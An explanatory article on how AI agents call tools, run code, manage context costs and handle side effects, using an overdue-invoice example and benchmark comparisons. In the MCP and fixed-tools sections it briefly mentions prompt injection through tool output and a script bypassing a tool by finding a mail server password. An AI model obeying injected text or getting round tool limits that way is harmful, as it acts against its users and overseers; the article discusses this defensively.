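# Code execution and tool use in AI agents: how models act on computers, check their work and handle side effects

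## How a language model acts on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again, until the task ends. Agents now repair software, search the web, fill in spreadsheets and send email. The language model takes in text and produces text, and is the same sort of system that answers questions in a chatbot.

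A language model acts on a computer by outputting a request in a fixed format, which other software reads and carries out. The software then returns the outcome to the model as more text. The model cannot change a file itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Developers call the request a tool call. It usually consists of a tool's name and some arguments, written in JSON, a text format for labelled data that programs can parse reliably. The software around the model is called the harness. It runs this loop, offers the tools, manages the text the model receives and enforces limits. Some agents mostly pick from a list of ready-made tools, while others write short programs, called code actions, for the harness to execute.

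### The first three turns of a task

For example, a company keeps forty invoices as text files, `1001.txt` to `1040.txt`, in the same folder as a ledger, `ledger.csv`, which has one row per invoice and a column for payments. On 1 December 2026 an employee asks an agent to find the overdue invoices, mark them in the ledger and email the customers a reminder. The harness gives the model two tools: `shell`, which runs a command on the computer that holds the folder, and `send_email`, which takes an address and a message.

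A shell is a program that runs the commands programmers type in a text window. GNU's *What is a shell?*, part of the manual for the widely used shell Bash, describes it as both a command interpreter and a programming language. A shell suits a language model well because all input and output is text and one command can combine several programs. The model uses the shell to reach the file system, the part of the operating system that keeps files under names in folders. But the mail server usually belongs to another company, so the harness handles email through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another.

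Before the first turn, the harness assembles the model's input text: standing instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Codex harness also inserts the name of the current folder, the type of shell and the rules on which folders the agent may write to. The tool list can include outside tools that the user has connected, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. For the invoice job, the harness should also include the date, because otherwise the model has no way to tell which invoices are late.

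The model's first output might be this:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "shell", "input": {"command": "ls -R"}}
```

The command `ls -R` lists a folder and every folder inside it. So far nothing has happened on the computer, because the line is only text. The harness now parses it, finds the tool named `shell`, starts the command, waits for it to finish and packs the outcome into a second piece of text. That text carries the same identifier, which ties the result to the request:

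```json
{"id": "call_1", "stdout": "invoices  ledger.csv ...", "stderr": "", "exit_code": 0}
```

Field names differ between providers, but Microsoft's reference for the OpenAI models it hosts shows the same three parts: ordinary output (`stdout`), error messages (`stderr`) and an exit code. The exit code is a number that a command returns when it finishes. According to GNU's *Exit Status*, it lies between 0 and 255, and zero means success. The other numbers are used for failures because a command can fail in many ways. A code of 127, for instance, means that the shell could not find the command.

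Here are the first three turns of the invoice job:

| Turn | Command in the model's tool call | Text that the harness returns | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls -R` | `ledger.csv`, `invoices` and forty file names | 0 |
| 2 | `rg "Due date" invoices` | `rg: command not found` | 127 |
| 3 | `grep -r "Due date" invoices` | forty lines, the first being `invoices/1001.txt:Due date: 2026-10-30` | 0 |

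The second turn fails because the command calls ripgrep, a fast search program that isn't installed on this computer. Nobody needs to step in, because the error goes back to the model as text, like any other result, and the model's next output uses grep, an older program found on almost every Unix system. Tools other than the shell report errors in much the same way. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to return the error message with a flag that marks it as an error. It also says that when a call lacks a required argument, Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

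After the third turn, the model has forty due dates, six of them before 1 December. Nothing it has received shows which of those six invoices the customers have already paid. It must read the ledger to find out, so the loop continues.

### The loop, and what it costs

Every turn has the same form, and the program that drives it is short:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request

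repeat:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
    for each tool call in output:
        result = execute(tool call)
        add result to context
```

("Turn" here means one pass through the loop. OpenAI uses the word for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which may take in hundreds of tool calls.)

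The loop stops when the model produces text without a tool call, typically a sentence reporting that the job is done. The harness ends the loop whether or not that sentence is true. A refusal by the model, a limit on the length of its output, or a cap on turns or spending can also stop the loop earlier. In its documentation for the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the Claude Code harness, Anthropic describes an agent that repairs failing software tests in four turns, and notes that a cap of two would have stopped it before it edited anything. In the invoice job, a cap could stop the agent after it has marked the ledger but before it has written to any customer.

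The variable `context` holds the text that the model receives at a given step. The model works only from this text and what it learned in training. It keeps no memory between calls, so Codex sends the whole history every time, and the history grows with each result. Developers measure its length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. For Claude, Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters. Each model has a maximum length, called its context window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the overview page for a model the company released in September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens, or about 3.5 million characters.

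Resending the history costs money. If each turn adds *k* tokens, then over *n* turns the model reads

*k* + 2*k* + ... + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens, a total that grows with the square of *n*. Fifty turns of 2,000 tokens each leave a context of 100,000 tokens, but the model has read 2.55 million along the way. At $8 per million input tokens, the price that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives for the current model, that comes to about $20.

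Caching eliminates most of this cost. The old context is an exact prefix of the new one, so the server can reuse the computation it has already done. Bolin writes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly instead of quadratically. At Anthropic's price of $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, the same fifty turns cost roughly $1.30, excluding the model's output and any charge for filling the cache. The saving depends on the prefix staying identical. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex listed its MCP tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses.

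### Reading and changing

The three commands in the trace only read, so an agent could run them repeatedly without changing the folder. The rest of the job has side effects, which are changes that an action leaves behind. Marking an invoice rewrites `ledger.csv`, and `send_email` puts a message in a customer's inbox.

Harnesses schedule tools that only read differently from tools that modify something. If Claude outputs several tool calls at once, the Agent SDK can run file reads and searches at the same time, but it runs modifying tools one after another so that they do not conflict. Anthropic puts the shell tool in the second group, although some commands, such as `ls -R`, modify nothing. This caution is reasonable because the harness would have to interpret each command to find out whether it lists a folder or deletes it. The SDK also treats tools that developers add as modifying tools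 unless the developer has labelled them read-only, in which case it relies on the label.

The model receives a tool's name, a description of the inputs and, later, the result, but never the code behind the tool. For example, `send_email` might deliver a message at once or place it in an outbox for a manager to approve. The model can take account of that difference only if it appears in the description or the result.

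Side effects also differ in whether they can be undone. Claude Code copies a file before editing it and can restore the old version on request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems such as databases and APIs. Many agents run their code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code can reach. Restoring the sandbox does not undo an external effect, meaning a side effect outside the sandbox, such as a reminder sent to a customer.

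### From ReAct to coding agents

The loop predates the products that made it familiar. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let one model alternate between written reasoning and choosing actions, which earlier work had mostly studied separately. An action, such as a Wikipedia search, goes to the environment and brings back an observation. A thought is free text that changes nothing outside the model, so no observation follows. Formally, the paper expands the set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought *â* from *L* changes the context from *c* to (*c*, *â*), and it helps only because the model can read it at the next step.

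The ReAct paper tested this on PaLM-540B, a Google model, mostly with a few worked examples in the prompt and no extra training. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best of six ReAct prompts solved 71% of 134 unseen games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. The ReAct prompts averaged 57%, so the choice of examples mattered. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the success rate was 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without, while human experts reached 59.6%.

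Acting did not always help. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, reasoning without actions scored slightly higher than ReAct, 29.4% to 27.4%. But in a sample that the researchers checked by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of pure reasoning and none of ReAct's. ReAct typically failed because its reasoning was faulty, including a tendency to get stuck repeating the same thought and action.

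*ReAct* credited its gains to mixing thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) rejects that explanation. It attributes the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but a weaker objection to the loop, because later agents no longer rely on a few examples in the prompt. Developers now train models directly on tool use. Anthropic, for example, reports optimising Claude on thousands of successful runs with the same shell and editing tools that it publishes.

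OpenAI made tool calls available to commercial developers on 13 June 2023 (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). Developers could describe functions to two of its models, which had been fine-tuned to detect when a request required a function and to output JSON that matched it. In *OpenAI*, a weblog note published that day, Willison called the feature "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern".

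Yao and colleagues had deliberately given their agents no way to buy anything or edit Wikipedia, but one of OpenAI's first examples turned a request to email someone about coffee into a call to `send_email`. OpenAI advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before an application sent email, posted online or made a purchase. It also pointed to a demonstration in which text from a tool's output steered the model into unintended actions. Planting such text is usually called prompt injection. In the invoice job, an instruction hidden in one of the forty files could enter the context the same way the due dates did.

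Coding agents combine the loop with a shell and a file editor. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and for general use in May; OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, report more than 4.4 million weekly downloads of Claude Code. They contrast coding agents with a simple banking agent that can only read a balance and withdraw, deposit or transfer money, whereas a coding agent can write and debug its own scripts and install any software it lacks. People soon used coding agents for tax preparation and for organising their notes, and Anthropic renamed its Claude Code SDK the Agent SDK.

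By late 2026 such agents work for days at a stretch. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as able to run loosely specified engineering work for that long while coordinating hundreds of subagents, each handling part of the task. The model scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, it scores 51.4%, compared with 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, it scores 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

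## Calling tools one at a time and acting by writing code

After three turns, the agent with the invoices has forty due dates but still has to find out which of the six late invoices the customers have paid. It got the dates with a single `grep` command. That command was a small code action because the tool call contained the text of a program, which opened the forty files.

Many business agents have no shell. Suppose the company's developers had instead supplied two narrow tools, `read_invoice` and `get_payment`, which each take an invoice number. The model could then work through the folder with JSON tool calls:

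```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "read_invoice", "input": {"number": 1001}}
{"id": "call_2", "name": "read_invoice", "input": {"number": 1002}}
...
{"id": "call_41", "name": "get_payment", "input": {"number": 1001}}
```

The search takes 46 calls, 40 for the invoices and 6 for the payments. The model can put several calls into one output, so it doesn't need 46 turns. But the text of all 40 invoices enters the context, and the model has to compare the dates itself.

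If the harness offers the same two tools as Python functions, the model can write the search as one script:

```python
invoices = [read_invoice(number=n) for n in range(1001, 1041)]
overdue = [i for i in invoices if i["due_date"] < "2026-12-01"]
for i in overdue:
    if get_payment(number=i["number"]) is None:
        print(i["number"], i["customer"], i["amount"])
```

A loop reads every invoice, a filter keeps the late ones, and a condition drops those the customers have paid. The script makes the same 46 calls, but the results go to the script, and the model receives only the printed lines. If customers have paid two of the six late invoices, the model receives four lines.

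The drawback is that the model writes the whole script before reading any invoices. The script depends on `read_invoice` returning a field named `due_date`, with dates written like `2026-10-30`. If the tool returned `30/10/2026`, the comparison would run without an error and pick the wrong invoices. With direct calls, the model would see the format in the first result and adjust.

### CodeAct and the comparisons that followed

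Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on code actions in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. In their approach, CodeAct, the model writes every action as Python code and receives the output or error message as its next observation. They argued that models have seen far more code in training than tool calls in any special format. Code can also keep a result in a variable, repeat a step, branch, and use existing software packages as they are.

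Wang and colleagues tested 17 models with three action formats: Python, JSON and structured text. On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use, they asked for one call at a time, so Python's loops and variables could not help. Python was the best format for only eight of the 17 models. GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 76.7% with Python and 82.7% with JSON. The researchers suspected that commercial developers had trained their models specifically on JSON calls.

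They wrote their own benchmark for tasks that combine several tools, with 82 problems in areas including travel planning and finance and a limit of ten turns per problem. The same GPT-4 version solved 74.4% with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns on average with Python. The often-quoted gain of 20 percentage points comes from this result and amounts to 17 more problems solved by the highest-scoring model. GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, a weaker model, gained slightly more, rising from 26.8% with JSON to 51.2% with Python. Python was best or tied for best for 12 of the 17 models, but Claude Instant did better with JSON (31.7% against 20.7%), and six of the eight open models stayed below 5% in every format.

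The models in that experiment are now several generations old. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with Python scripts on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. It used 309 items from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts as with JSON calls, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost 20 to 27 points. All three wrote the two characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so Python rejected the script.

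Patel and colleagues conclude that success with scripts follows model generation. Most of their results fit, but GPT-5.4-mini is an exception because it mishandled line breaks, which GPT-5-nano, an older small model, wrote correctly. The losses look more like one formatting fault, which a harness could probably repair, than a general weakness at acting through code.

The test also provides little evidence about combining tools. Its functions only return the arguments they receive, so even in the items that chain several calls, a model has to work out the intermediate values itself. The test does show that most current models write a call in Python about as accurately as in JSON.

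The difference is larger when a task needs many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 issued every required JSON call in tests with up to 70 of them, but its score fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With a script, it issued all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol issued all 100 with either method, so the limit depends on the model. Scripts used more tokens than JSON below about 26 calls, because their instructions are longer, but fewer above that. At 48 calls, scripts used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097.

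Whether a coding agent calls tools or writes code affects its costs more than its pass rate. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) removed all the usual tools from Claude Code and Codex and left one that runs Python and shell code. They gave both agents a set of computation tasks and 100 repairs to real software. Pass rates stayed within three points of those with the full set of tools. Compared with the cheapest alternative, costs fell by 25% for Claude Code on computation and by 20% for Codex on repairs. Claude Code's repairs cost 14% more, partly because the model had to write each file edit as a script, though this difference was within the noise.

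### MCP and its two costs

The agents described so far have had few tools, but business agents often have hundreds, mostly because of MCP. MCP is a shared standard that each agent and each service implements once, so connecting ten agents to twenty services takes 30 implementations instead of 200 separate connections.

A company that runs a service, such as a customer database, publishes an MCP server. This program lists the service's tools, each with a name, description and argument schema, and executes calls to them. The harness contains an MCP client, which fetches the list and forwards the model's calls. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024. By April 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 300 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026).

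Anthropic names two costs of calling MCP tools directly. Tool descriptions fill the context, and every intermediate result passes through the model.

Estimates of the length of a description vary. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) assumes 200 tokens per tool, and *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives a range of 200 to 500. Real servers can exceed both. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists five common servers whose 58 tools take about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 each. If the harness sends all *N* descriptions on each of *K* turns, and description *i* has τ<sub>*i*</sub> tokens, the model reads

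*K* × (τ<sub>1</sub> + τ<sub>2</sub> + ... + τ<sub>*N*</sub>)

tokens of descriptions over the session.

Suppose the company connects its agent to 200 tools of 400 tokens each, and an employee asks it to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting into a customer's record. Anthropic puts such a transcript at about 50,000 tokens. Leaving out the instructions and the request itself, the model reads:

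| Turn | Tool descriptions | Transcript | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model requests the transcript | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| 2. It writes the transcript into a call to the customer database | 80,000 | 50,000 | 130,000 |
| 3. It reports that the job is done | 80,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 |
| Total | 240,000 | 150,000 | 390,000 |

The transcript counts twice on the third turn, once as a result and once as an argument. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the job costs about $3.10, or about $1.50 with caching. But caching doesn't shorten the context, and the model must still output 50,000 tokens of transcript without a copying error.

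A script avoids both the copying and most of the reading:

```python
transcript = get_document(id="meeting-0412")
update_record(customer="C-207", notes=transcript)
```

The code stores the transcript in a variable and passes it to the next call, so the transcript never reaches the model. If the model also loads only the two tool descriptions it needs, it reads roughly 3,000 tokens over the whole job.

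Anthropic proposed this arrangement, code execution with MCP, in November 2025. The harness presents each MCP tool as a code file, and the model looks through the folders, opens the files it needs and writes a script that calls them. Anthropic wrote that this cut one job from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, a reduction of 98.7%. The figure describes a single example, like the one above, and comes with no success rate, so it shows a possible saving, not necessarily a typical one. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, called the idea solid but noted that Anthropic had released no code for it.

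Anthropic later reported much smaller average savings. On complex research tasks, letting Claude call tools from code reduced mean token use from 43,588 to 27,297, or 37%. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* reports that filtering search results in code used 24% fewer input tokens and improved performance by 11% on average.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026), an independent test from November 2026, found larger savings. Rai built a simulated company with 12 MCP servers and 42 tools, and set the analysis plan before running the final tests. Three open models attempted 119 tasks, and a program checked the state of the simulated systems to determine whether each attempt succeeded. The last column shows the result when the tool descriptions omitted the fields each tool returns.

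| Model | Direct calls: success | Tokens per task | Scripts: success | Tokens per task | Scripts, return fields not described: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 26,602 | 99.2% | 4,362 | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 16,779 | 89.1% | 5,112 | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 74,608 | 55.5% | 7,553 | 16.0% |

Scripts used 70% to 90% fewer tokens. They also clearly raised success for Qwen and Nemotron, but Gemma's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Without a description of the return fields, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with scripts than with direct calls. This is the `due_date` problem from the invoice script. If an MCP server describes only its inputs, scripts could therefore do worse than direct calls, at least for weaker models. Rai tested small models with their reasoning mode off, and Qwen, the strongest of them, barely needed the extra description.

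A script also fixes the plan in advance. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, ran three models of the GPT-4 family on MCP-Bench, whose tasks involve real MCP servers. Scripts needed fewer tokens and turns than direct calls, and the quality of the results was mostly similar. But scripts scored lower on some of the tasks that spanned three servers, typically because the model had left out a branch the task needed. A model making direct calls could notice this and change course, whereas a model with a failed script had to write a new one. The size of this effect is uncertain because only four tasks spanned three servers. The explanation is still plausible, and OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* similarly recommends scripts when the steps are predictable and direct calls when each result should influence the next decision.

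### Loading tools on demand

A harness can reduce the space that tool descriptions take up in the context without switching to scripts. It leaves most of them out and gives the model a search tool. When the model searches for "email", for example, the harness adds the full descriptions of the matching tools, and the model calls those tools as usual. The start of the context stays the same, so the cache still works.

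In Anthropic's example, this cut the context used at the start of a task from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Choosing the wrong tool when several have similar names is among the most common errors, and a shorter list gives the model fewer tools to confuse.

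The technique is now widespread. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, Codex ranks MCP tools by how well their text matches the query. Hermes, an open-source agent, switches to search when tool descriptions would take up more than 10% of the context window. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that Claude Code defers descriptions by default, except with older models and in some third-party deployments. Cloudflare, which runs network services, goes furthest. Its MCP server covers about 2,500 operations in roughly 1,000 tokens by offering one tool for searching and one for running code.

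Controlled comparisons provide stronger evidence for token savings than for gains in accuracy. Rai put a small model in front of the agent to pick the tools for each task. When the agent called tools directly, this reduced tokens by 38% to 52%, but only Nemotron's success rate rose clearly, from 36.1% to 56.3%. Gemma's stayed the same and Qwen's fell slightly. Adding the small model to an agent that already wrote scripts brought no significant gain, even after Rai doubled the number of tasks. When Patel and colleagues increased the number of tool descriptions in the context to 128, the accuracy of JSON calls fell by only 2.3 points on average. A long list of tools seems to reduce accuracy less for strong models than for weak ones. For strong models, the main reason to load tools on demand is cost.

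### Command-line programs or MCP

Many services that publish an MCP server also have a command-line program, such as GitHub's `gh`. An agent with a shell needs only the shell's tool description to run `gh`, because models learned such programs from manuals and forums during training. Willison wrote in 2025 that he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries worked better for him.

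*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares how many tokens agents use with MCP and with the command line. Advocates of the command line often cite an estimate that MCP uses 35 times as many. The researchers gave seven harnesses and five models the same GitHub job, which included creating a branch, changing a file and proposing the change for review, and checked the result in the repository. In thirteen pairs of successful runs with the same harness and model, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive because they ran most configurations only once, and it does not support 35 as a general figure.

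The harness mattered more. With no MCP server connected, the median run took 14,660 tokens in pi, a minimal harness, and 410,797 in Claude Code, although the Claude Code figure comes from only two runs. Hermes, which fetched GitHub's tool descriptions on demand, used about a third as many tokens with MCP as the four harnesses that sent all 44 descriptions every time. Hermes differs from them in other ways too, so on-demand loading may not explain the whole gap. Claude Code and Codex were among the four even though both can load descriptions on demand, so developers should check what their harness actually sends.

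These runs compare real products, in which the MCP server and the command-line program may offer different operations. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, removed that difference by presenting identical operations in both styles. In a simulated household, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with MCP-style calls, but in a simulated shop it scored 59.5% with commands and 64.4% with MCP-style calls. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest of their six models, scores in the two styles never differed by more than four points. Shi and colleagues invented the commands for the experiment, so their models could not benefit from already knowing a program like `gh`. Even so, the results give no reason to expect either style to be better in general.

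Access is a better basis than token use for choosing between MCP and command-line tools. Anthropic, which has an interest in its own protocol, concedes that command-line programs work well on a developer's machine. It recommends MCP for agents that run in the cloud, where there may be no shell and the protocol provides a standard way to log in. According to *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026), command-line tools "grant full capability by default", while an MCP server exposes only the operations its developer has declared. An agent that can run `gh` to open an issue can usually also use it to delete a repository, if the employee's login permits it.

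### The case for fixed tools

The same reasoning applies to any tool with a narrow purpose. The `send_email` tool in the invoice job accepts any address and any message. The company could replace it with `send_reminder`, which takes only an invoice number. It would look up the customer's address, insert the approved text, and send nothing if the ledger shows a payment or the customer received a reminder in the past week. These rules hold whatever the model outputs. The tool's login needs permission only to send reminders, and the harness can reject a call with a missing or unexpected argument before running it.

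Logs of individual tool calls are also easier to read. An auditor who finds `send_reminder(1001)` in a log knows what the agent did. With a script, the auditor has to work out which branches ran and what values the variables held.

Someone has to write each fixed tool, and together the tools cover only the jobs that developers foresaw. A script can call fixed tools, though, so a company can use both. OpenAI runs model-written JavaScript in an environment with no direct network access and no general file system, where a program can affect outside systems only through the tools that the developer has enabled. When the program calls one of the developer's own functions, the request goes to the developer's application, which can check the arguments and permissions as it would for a direct call. But a script in an ordinary shell may be able to bypass the tool, for example if it finds the mail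 server's password in a file.

Even with these checks, OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval. Developers can mark each tool as callable by the model, by a script or by both. For the invoices, a sensible setting would let scripts call `read_invoice` and `get_payment` but allow only direct calls to `send_reminder`.

One reason for this caution is that scripts can fail halfway. Suppose the model writes this loop for the four unpaid invoices:

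```python
for i in unpaid:
    mark_overdue(number=i["number"])
    send_email(address=i["email"], message=reminder(i))
```

If the third customer has no email address on file, the script stops with an error. By then it has marked three invoices and sent two emails, and Python doesn't undo any of this. The model receives the error message and anything the script printed earlier. This script printed nothing, so the model can't tell from the context how many customers have had a reminder. If the model adds the missing address and runs the script again, the first two customers get a second email.

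A series of direct calls can also stop partway, but the context then holds a separate result for each call that succeeded. A script can leave nearly the same record by printing a line after each email. A harness may retry a call even when the model has made no mistake, so OpenAI advises developers to make tools idempotent where possible, meaning that a repeated call has no further effect.

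## The parts of a coding agent

Before the agent emails the four customers, it must mark their invoices in `ledger.csv`. With only a shell, the model might output this command:

```
sed -i 's/^1001,unpaid/1001,overdue/' ledger.csv
```

The program `sed` replaces one piece of text with another. If the ledger has a space after the comma, `sed` finds no match, changes nothing, prints nothing and still reports success with exit code 0. A tool made for editing could return an error instead. Coding agents usually have such a tool, along with several other parts:

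| Part | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | A command | Output, errors, exit code | The command never finishes, or does nothing without an error |
| File viewer | A file name and a range of lines | Those lines | The range is too short to make sense of, or fills the context |
| Editor | The old text or its line numbers, and the new text | The changed file | The new text breaks the file |
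| Search | A word or pattern | Matching files and lines | Hundreds of matches come back |
| Context management | The whole history | A shorter history | An instruction disappears |
| Instruction file | Rules and facts from the user | Text in the context | It adds cost without helping |
| Skill | A task that fits its description | A written procedure | The procedure conflicts with the task |
| Subagent | A task in words | A final response | The response omits something important |
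| Stopping rule | The latest output and running totals | Another turn, or the end | The run ends too early or too late |

### SWE-agent and the design of tools

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure how much such tools matter when the model stays the same. They argued that language models need software designed for them, just as programmers have editors designed for people. They used SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 Python projects. A solution counts if it passes the project's tests.

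SWE-agent's search commands return up to 50 matches. If there are more, they return only a message telling the model to narrow the search. The file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. The editor replaces a range of lines, and a linter, a program that detects mistakes such as a missing bracket, checks the result. If the edit introduces a serious error, the harness discards it and prompts the model to try again. Otherwise, the editor returns the new version. The harness keeps the last five tool results in full and shortens each earlier one to a single line.

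On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with SWE-agent's tools and 11.0% with a plain shell when the prompt included a worked example. Without the example, it solved 16.3% and 7.3%. The tools therefore added 7 to 9 points. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.7 points, but that compares SWE-agent with the example to the shell without it.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

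| Version of SWE-agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| Editor without the linter | 15.0% |
| No editor | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All tool results kept in full | 15.0% |

A gap of three points is nine problems, which could be chance, but the model solved 23 fewer problems without the editor. It did worse with a search that shows one match at a time, like the search in a programmer's editor, than with no search commands, because it stepped through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

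The linter is meant to stop one bad edit from leading to more. On the full benchmark, 52% of runs contained at least one failed edit. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but that rate fell to 57.2% after one failure.

### How much of this strong models still need

Lieret and Yang, who helped write SWE-agent, later built mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. The SWE-bench website now uses it to compare language models.

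Whether a shell is enough depends on the model. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one harness and switched its parts on and off. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table shows success rates with a full set of file, search and web tools and with the shell alone.

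| Model | SWE-bench Verified: all tools | Shell only | Terminal-Bench: all tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest model kept calling tools that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench. The largest Nemotron did slightly better with only the shell, and its cost on SWE-bench fell by 53% because it combined several operations in each command. General ability doesn't fully explain these differences, since Mistral had the highest SWE-bench score with all tools but lost 23 points with only the shell. A third of its shell-only runs on SWE-bench ended before it had edited any file.

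For the strongest models, the extra tools hardly affect success on software repair. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 36, 35 and 35 problems in three runs with all the tools, 36 and 37 in two runs without the editing tools, and 34 with the editing tools but no shell.

Liu and Han also ran seven models in three complete harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product. Unlike most earlier comparisons, theirs repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hard problems, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of problems at the median, the same as rerunning an unchanged setup. Switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of easier problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models.

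Other comparisons mostly agree. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of the variation in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tested agents on making software faster. Results differed by up to 3.3 points across three harnesses and up to 12.7 points across models.

Some gaps are much larger. *Position* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score varies by 20 points or more between harnesses on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests coding under constraints, reports 58.5% for GPT-5.4-Mini in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, another open-source harness. Two other models scored over ten points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly when the research group re-ran models on a new version of its setup,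 which included an upgraded harness.

These results are compatible with the small average differences. A poor fit between a harness and a model, or between a harness and a benchmark, can lower scores a lot. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% after researchers connected it to the benchmark properly. They also found poor fits themselves. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard problems. Once a harness works with a strong model, though, more elaborate tools seem to add little on this kind of task.

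The harness has a larger effect on cost. Before work starts, Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive of the three harnesses cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. But a small harness isn't always cheap. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and its history grew with every step.

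### Knowing when to stop

Part of OpenCode's deficit with Qwen came from its stopping rule. OpenCode limits the length of each model response, and 34 runs ended when a response hit that limit, usually before the model had edited anything. All but one of those runs failed. Claude Code hit its limit in 52 runs, but it sent the model a message to continue, and only one of them ended there. Adding that message to OpenCode raised success on the affected problems only from 58.5% to 63.4%. That difference could be due to chance, so the early stop was probably not the only problem.

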